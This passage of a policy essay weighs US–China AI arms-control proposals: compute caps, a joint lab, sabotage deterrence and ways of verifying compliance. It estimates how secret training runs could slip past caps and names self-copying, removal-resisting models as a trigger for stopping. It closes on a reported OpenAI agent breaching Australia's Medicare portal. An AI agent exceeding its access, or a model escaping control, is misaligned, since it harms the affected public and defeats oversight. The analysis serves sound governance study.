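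Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he wants the benefits of AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. In December he said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

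Raschka estimates the lead at about three months, roughly one 90-day waiting period, which supports Lifland on this point. A rule that bound only American companies might reduce the risk a little, but it could not provide years of extra time.

China has little reason to accept Amodei's version of a deal. His September essay also urged the US government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, Amodei asked Congress for three bills on chip controls (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Chinese negotiators would most want these controls removed. An opinion writer in Townhall (2026), who met Communist Party advisers and heads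 of Chinese AI laboratories, heard complaints about export controls first and about remote access to computing power next.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use threats to obtain a deal that slows both countries. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they would also confirm the suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment.

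An agreement could also set limits that apply only when something goes wrong. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs linked to enforceable brakes. If a model showed it could, for example, copy itself to other computers and resist removal, both countries would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such triggers would work, because armies want many of the abilities that would set them off. Their objection is strong for hacking but weaker for signs that a model is escaping control, because no army wants that in its own systems.

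### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted the most restrictive treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Their draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations a company uses:

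| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not add more than 10²³ operations of training to any of them.

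The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be too slow to break the main limit.

Better algorithms would undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years they would have fallen by a factor of 27, and the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about eight weeks instead of four years. The draft therefore also bans research on better ways to train general AI models, except for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would look for violations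 partly by interviewing researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence, they would first impose sanctions and could then disrupt its project by other means.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could expose secrets. According to Foreign Affairs, American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, so a limit on training would deprive the United States of its largest advantage. China would have to admit inspectors to its data centres and stop trying to overtake the United States. Its existing models would remain slightly behind, but it would no longer have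 to fear American companies using their extra chips to widen the gap.

Monitoring chips and researchers would also give governments new powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, one to ten people might be in charge of the world's most powerful technology.

Part of the draft may be out of date. Scher and colleagues designed it to prevent anyone from training dangerous systems, and they write that limits on training would not be enough once AI could do much of the work of developing better AI. Governments would then also have to control how companies run their existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. Eight months after the draft appeared, *Pacing the Frontier* reported that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

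### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, had earlier proposed that the two countries build advanced AI together. They argue that disarmament suits AI badly. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but giving up advanced AI also means giving up the medicines and wealth it might have produced. Unlike missiles, software costs almost nothing to share. If each country always had the other's best model, neither could use a better one to dominate.

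A simple promise to share would not work, because either country could hide its best model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to merge a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged laboratory enough money, talent and chips to stay ahead of everyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power used to run the models, since a model is of little use to a country with too few chips to run it.

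If the equal split covered all the computing power that the two countries' firms now control, American firms would have to hand over about three-sevenths of theirs, and each country would end up with about 40 per cent of the world total. China would give up its independent programme and some secrecy, but it would gain chips that the United States now refuses to sell it.

The plan also leaves much of the cheating problem unsolved. Either government could keep its best researchers at home in a secret laboratory, so the joint laboratory would no longer be the best. To rule this out, each would need to monitor the other's data centres, much as under MIRI's treaty. If the plan worked, it might speed up AI development by combining the best people and the most chips. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful, because it would have no rival to beat.

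### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty to halt AI development would be "toothless", since neither side could verify it and each would suspect the other of working in secret. They propose relying on fear of sabotage instead. If the United States came close to building a superintelligence, China would have reason to stop the project, because the United States could dominate China if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

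"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which rival countries can sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Spies would find out what a rival was building. Hackers or bribed insiders could then secretly corrupt its training data, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, the other country could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could use missiles. Burying a large data centre would add years to construction and would not keep out hackers. Each country would therefore expect to lose any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and would not start one.

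*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a similar arrangement as a possible default and notes that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. Neither the United States nor China would have to sign an agreement or reveal its secrets, but each would have to accept that its most ambitious projects were vulnerable.

The main criticism is that the attacks might not stay limited. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country falling behind in an AI race has a strong incentive to attack before its rival's advantage becomes permanent. They write that it is "hotly contested" whether such an attack could disable the rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

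Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments can manage this danger, as the superpowers managed nuclear deterrence. Each side should say in advance what it would do at each stage, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberweapons would reduce the need for missiles. Companies should also build data centres far from cities. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project complies, would keep ordinary commercial services from becoming targets.

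These are sensible precautions, but several need the rival's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues even suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Their alternative to a treaty would thus depend on several smaller agreements. Another problem is that training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives saboteurs cover, but it could also lead a government expecting sabotage to mistake a fault for an attack and retaliate. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

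### Which proposals bear on miscalculation?

Limits on use and limits on capability address different dangers. Even if both countries kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions, a company could lose control of a new model. MIRI's ban, if both countries obeyed it, would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, but an army could still connect an old model to its missiles.

Most of the proposals deal with terrorism, loss of control or a permanent shift in power, and affect miscalculation only indirectly. MIRI's treaty or a joint laboratory might calm a leader who feared that a rival was about to gain military supremacy. That would remove one motive for war, but not necessarily a miscalculation, because the leader might be right about the rival. Deterrence by sabotage could make miscalculation more likely, because a state might sabotage a rival's project that it believed was too dangerous,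 based on incomplete intelligence about work inside a data centre.

Shared testing could help more directly if it covered military advice, for example by checking how often a model mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack. Brookings's list includes mistaken recommendations only if they could damage critical infrastructure. A rule of human control would stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but none of the proposals would limit the advice an AI system may give the human who decides.

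## Could each side check that the other was complying?

Some opponents of an agreement expect China to sign it and then break it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American law would hold American companies to the treaty, while Communist Party members would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They add that China trails in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains when everyone else slows down. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, published the article.

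China is behind, so it has a reason to want limits whether or not it plans to cheat, since a cap would let its companies catch up lawfully. Dodge and Hochberg's charge that it would cheat is a claim about its intentions, based on its conduct under trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. The charge fits China's 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation better than it fits Beijing's cool response to American plans for a slowdown, which a government planning to cheat should have welcomed. Still, Washington could not rule it out. Even if racing is dangerous enough to make this a stag hunt, restraint is the better choice for Washington only if it is at least 50 per cent confident that China will hold back too. Anyone who takes the charge seriously would need verification to be that confident.

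Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". This is a good argument about the use of a finished model, but a weaker one about building a new model, which takes many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and somewhere to put them. Their alternative, stricter export controls, also requires American officials to find out where chips go.

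*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that each side used its declared computing power the way it said it did, and that neither side has a large amount of undeclared computing power.

### Chip counts and supply-chain records

Almost every advanced AI chip passes through a few factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could therefore record every new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Any factory that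 inspectors could not track, including any of China's own, would have to stop production.

A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known location sends it a coded challenge and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by readiness, and expects this one to need engineering work but no new science. Fortune (2025) reports that US authorities have already used a simpler method to catch smugglers, hiding location trackers, some the size of a smartphone, in selected server shipments.

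All this works best for chips that nobody has made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. With further work, they could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Unless American intelligence has much better figures, Washington could not tell from chip counts alone whether a Chinese declaration was complete.

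### Satellites and power records

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so it needs cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has tall cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that few buildings that small have such equipment. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, though four is a tiny sample and intelligence agencies may do better.

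Governments can use satellites today without anyone's permission. Electricity records are less independent evidence, because the other country's utilities hold them. Inspectors would look for a large load that barely changes between day and night as a sign of an AI data center. But cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and US officials have counted 137 in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

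A government could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Hiding data centres underwater has also been suggested. Teague (2026) writes in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that it remains unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale needed to train frontier models, and that nobody has seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

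### Inspectors and hardware that reports its work

Satellites are little help in detecting a violation inside a declared data centre, because the same chips can answer users' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next, in the same building and with the same cooling. Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready now, and inspectors could count the chips and check that idle ones were switched off. But to learn what the chips were computing, inspectors would need to see code and model weights, which each side fears the other will steal.

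One solution is to build into each chip a meter that counts its operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. China would also have to believe that an American-designed meter contained no back door. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

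Harack and colleagues see more promise in devices outside the chip, which engineers could perhaps design and install within months. If inspectors combined these with the methods that Baker and colleagues describe for rerunning work and measuring power, a check might go like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips and turn them into short codes. A code reveals nothing about the data, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that they match it.
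2. The company declares what it ran, for example that it was only serving an approved model to customers.
3. Inspectors pick some periods at random. The company sends the full data for those periods to a neutral data centre that the two governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there check the data against the codes, then rerun the work to see whether it gives the same results.
5. Power meters at the original site show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used.
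6. The inspectors learn whether the company complied, and nothing else.

Random checks suit this problem because training takes so long. If inspectors reran one day in twenty, chosen at random, and a rerun always exposed a false declaration, a forbidden 90-day run would have only about a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection. Lawfare notes that cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to compute with private data without revealing it.

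Engineers have so far built only parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which puts network recorders on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has an interest in sounding optimistic. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The recordings would provide raw evidence about declared clusters but would not help find undeclared ones.

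Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and external devices until research advances substantially. Five years may be too long if AI companies are as close to automating their own research as their employees said in July. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on shipping records, satellites, ordinary inspections and informants.

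### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A large secret project needs engineers, builders, electricians and people to buy the chips, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues describe three methods that rely on this: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own spying. All three could begin with little preparation. Their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. A Chinese engineer who exposed a violation would probably risk far more than an American one, who could go to Congress or the press. Whistleblowing might therefore expose cheating more often in the United States than in China, which would worsen the imbalance that Dodge and Hochberg complain about. Spying does not require the other government's consent, but publishing the evidence may reveal its source.

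Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong together. If shipping records, satellites and informants each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. In practice the failures would often coincide, because a small project buys fewer chips, needs less cooling and employs fewer people, which makes it harder to detect by any of the three methods.

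### How big would a secret training run be?

Suppose the two governments ban any training run above 10²⁷ operations, the cap in two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a company would need about 320,000 chips to exceed the cap in that time.

That speed is realistic for an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the chip's maximum as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so the example assumes a fifth of the maximum. With 16-bit numbers, which developers have long used for training, the maximum is half as high, so the example assumes about 40 per cent of it. Nvidia now sells better chips, but according to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips of the H100's generation in December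 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that each H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment. The whole cluster would draw about 465 megawatts before cooling, a quarter of the total capacity OpenAI reported at the end of 2025. At about $31,000 each, the chips alone would cost $10 billion. Nvidia's newer GB200 does the work of 2.53 H100s on 2,090 watts, so 127,000 of them could do the same work on roughly 265 megawatts. Both clusters would draw far more than the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

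A company willing to wait could manage with much less. The table shows the effect of training for longer and of waiting for better algorithms. It assumes that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to a third each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Secret run | H100s needed | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 320,000 | 465 MW |
| 360 days | 80,000 | 116 MW |
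| 90 days, after three years of better algorithms | 12,000 | 17 MW |
| 360 days, after three years of better algorithms | 3,000 | 4 MW |

In an open race, a model that took a year to train might be out of date before it was finished. Under a cap, the side that complies stops advancing, so a side that cheats can train a model slowly and still get ahead.

Splitting the same chips among several sites would make each site less conspicuous. If the company put 5,000 H100s in each of 64 places, each site would draw about 7 megawatts. But chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and connections between cities are much slower than cables inside a building. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, but Harack and colleagues assume, to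 be safe, that large models will eventually be trained this way with little loss. Sixty-four small sites would be harder to spot in photographs, but they would need 64 sets of builders and technicians, which would make it easier for an informant to expose the cheating.

Better algorithms are the most serious problem because they weaken the cap. After three years, a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁷ did at the start, and it would be legal. To keep banning models of that ability, negotiators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and each cut would make the smallest forbidden run harder to find. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations is already low enough to make violations hard to find. Breaking it in 90 days would take about 320 H100s, which draw less than half a megawatt. A treaty with a cap that low would have to account for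 nearly every chip, which is why the draft strictly limits chips outside monitored facilities.

A company could also misuse the chips it had declared, without building a secret site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have broken the 10²⁷ cap in 90 days with less than a fifth of them, and satellites would have shown nothing unusual. Only an informant or the unfinished methods for checking workloads would be likely to reveal such a run. At present, either country would struggle to build a huge data centre in secret, but could probably hide a forbidden run in a declared one.

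### Checking a promise about use

Limits on use are much harder to verify. Suppose China promises that a human will always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Its missiles and bunkers look the same from space whether a person or a program gives the order, and engineers could switch from one to the other with a software update. The public learned how the Soviet Perimeter system worked only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. An inspector in the bunker might see an officer at a console, but could not tell whether the officer weighed the evidence or approved whatever appeared on the screen. Nuclear powers are also unlikely to admit inspectors, because knowing how a command system works would help an enemy disable it.

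Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of work. Compliance is hard to check because the weapons move around and armies keep their software secret.

A pledge on nuclear launch may still be worth having, because most governments want to control their own nuclear weapons whatever a rival does. A similar pledge for drones or air defences would be much more fragile, because an army could react faster by breaking it and its enemy could not prove the violation.

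### What happened under an unverified ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, shows that a country can cheat on a ban for years when there are no inspectors. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected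 to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The convention also failed to reassure the Soviet Union, the side that was cheating. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. But until he toured the former American facilities in December 1991, Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme, believed the Americans were still making them. Dodge and Hochberg assume that Beijing would know that the United States was complying. The Soviet case suggests that Beijing might not, and a government that believes its rival is cheating has another reason to cheat.

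The ban did have some value. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and the United States and Britain could cite a broken promise when they pressed Moscow to end its programme. An unverified AI treaty might similarly restrain governments that had little wish to break it, and give whistleblowers a rule to point to. But it could not give Washington or Beijing much confidence that the other was complying.

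Dodge and Hochberg are right that Moscow broke its promises, but verification made another Soviet violation much less useful than the secret one. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Washington protested for years. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, which had never gone into service.

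Detecting a violation helps only if someone acts on it. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. Those governments had years to respond. A government that discovered a secret training run might have only weeks before the run finished, after which the other side could copy the model to as many places as it liked.

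## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have one shared statement about nuclear weapons, from 2024, and a dialogue and an incident channel, both announced in September 2026. They also reached an understanding about military decisions in November 2026, but the public knows of it only from an American official's account. Neither country has agreed to limit how powerful its AI systems may become or to let the other inspect its data centres.

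### From a Chinese paper to a joint statement

China set out its position on military AI in a paper for a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in Geneva in December 2021. The dangers Lonergan quotes from the paper include strategic miscalculation, "undermining of strategic mutual trust" and "escalation of conflicts". The paper urged countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also said weapon systems should stay under human control and people should be able to stop them at any time. These were recommendations to all governments, and China did not offer to let anyone check whether it followed them.

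The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The two sides issued no joint text. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

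Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point. The two leaders also said that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, a phrase close to the wording of China's 2021 paper.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi did not say what counts as control. The United States already had a broader rule for itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

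### The two versions of the September 2026 agreement

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. American and other specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels for dialogue would achieve. By July, officials were planning to hold an AI dialogue before Xi's return visit in September. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

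On the weekend before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations.

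Xi met Trump at the White House the same day. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the talks, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths and not guard against each other, which was probably a complaint about chip controls. He also said they should keep talking about AI's risks and benefits, prevent its misuse and keep it under human control.

The White House published its account of the results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts, and the Chinese passage also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

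| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

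The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". If the channel covered only what researchers call superintelligence, there would be nothing to report yet. Given Trump's broader meaning, the two governments probably have the same range of incidents in mind, but a written definition would be safer.

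Neither passage mentions military uses of AI. The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two armed forces will conclude "as soon as possible". A mistake by an AI system during a naval confrontation might therefore fall under the AI channel, the military memorandum or both. The AI channel came out of talks between economic officials, who would not normally handle a confrontation at sea.

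### Has the dialogue met?

Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they regarded the New York conversation as the first. But that conversation took place before Trump and Xi had announced the dialogue and was one item in a round of trade negotiations, so it could also be seen as separate from the dialogue.

China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to continue talks through an intergovernmental AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. It stressed that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese department.

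In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the agenda was for the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. As of 17 November, the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

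Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions a session of the dialogue. There seems to have been no public report of one by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

The most far-reaching commitment is also the least documented. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. Bessent put the rule in three ways:

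- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version is much broader than the others. Taken literally, it would require a person to take part whenever a ship's defences chose which incoming missile to shoot down. The other two would leave that choice to the machine and apply only to something like an air campaign or a large cyberattack, depending on what "major" means. The third version covers only the launch of an operation, so it might allow AI to run the operation afterwards.

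"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who watches a screen while software orders a strike is involved in some sense, but doesn't control the decision.

Xinhua published two accounts of the meeting, and neither contains this rule. The English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account has the same sentence and adds that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither account mentions military decisions, and both present human control as something Xi called for. They do report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

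Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. The rule is consistent with China's 2021 paper, which already called for people to be able to stop any weapon system, and governments often omit parts of private meetings from their public summaries. But Beijing can more easily reinterpret or deny a promise it has not published. In 2024, by contrast, both governments put the nuclear statement in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

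Bessent said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the rule. That competition continued in the same week, when the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent also said in the CNBC interview that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence.

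### Declarations with other countries

The two governments have sometimes supported wider declarations on military AI, but rarely the same ones. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Later that year the United States launched its own political declaration, which dozens of countries joined but China did not. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China again did not. Neither country signed at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

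The United States and China have also voted differently at the United Nations. In December 2023 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted against another resolution on the subject in committee.

None of these texts is legally binding, and a government's position on them can change quickly. Washington went from promoting such declarations to refusing one within three years, so a verbal understanding between Trump and Xi may not last if either leader loses interest in it.

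### Is this the start of arms control?

Lonergan, writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, classed the September steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, partly because they would not change the balance of AI power between the two countries. Lonergan proposes judging them by whether they help each side understand the other and reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation, a standard the channel could meet without slowing down any company.

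Lonergan argues that both countries might want such measures because they face a trade-off. They expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command systems, but worry about what it could do in a nuclear crisis. China's leaders also worry that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. A measure that lowers the risk of a misunderstanding without weakening either military is easier to accept than a cap on frontier models.

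This analysis fits the dialogue and the channel well, but not the rule that Bessent described afterwards. That rule, a ban on autonomous major operations, would limit how armies may use AI, as the Lima statement does. It would therefore count as arms control in the broad sense, even though neither side could check the other's compliance.

Even if Lonergan's classification is right, the September steps could lead to something larger, since such measures often preceded larger agreements in the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere that August. In September 1971 they agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed SALT I. Regular meetings may help even without a treaty. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit mattered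 because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

The earlier steps did not necessarily cause the later ones. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders, which gave them a reason to want both the hotline and the test ban. The 1971 agreement grew out of the SALT negotiations, which had begun in 1969, so in that case arms control talks produced the confidence-building measure.

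Other countries took the early steps and stopped there. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. They have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, and they fought a war in 1999. The United States and China set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the US defence secretary.

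The September steps are therefore weak evidence that limits will follow. They could still make limits easier to negotiate if the two governments used the dialogue to agree on definitions, starting with what counts as an incident.

### Testing the incident channel on the Medicare breach

The United States and China have left much undefined, as a recent case shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

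Australia is an American ally and has no part in the US–China channel. But suppose the agent had broken into a Chinese health insurance portal instead.

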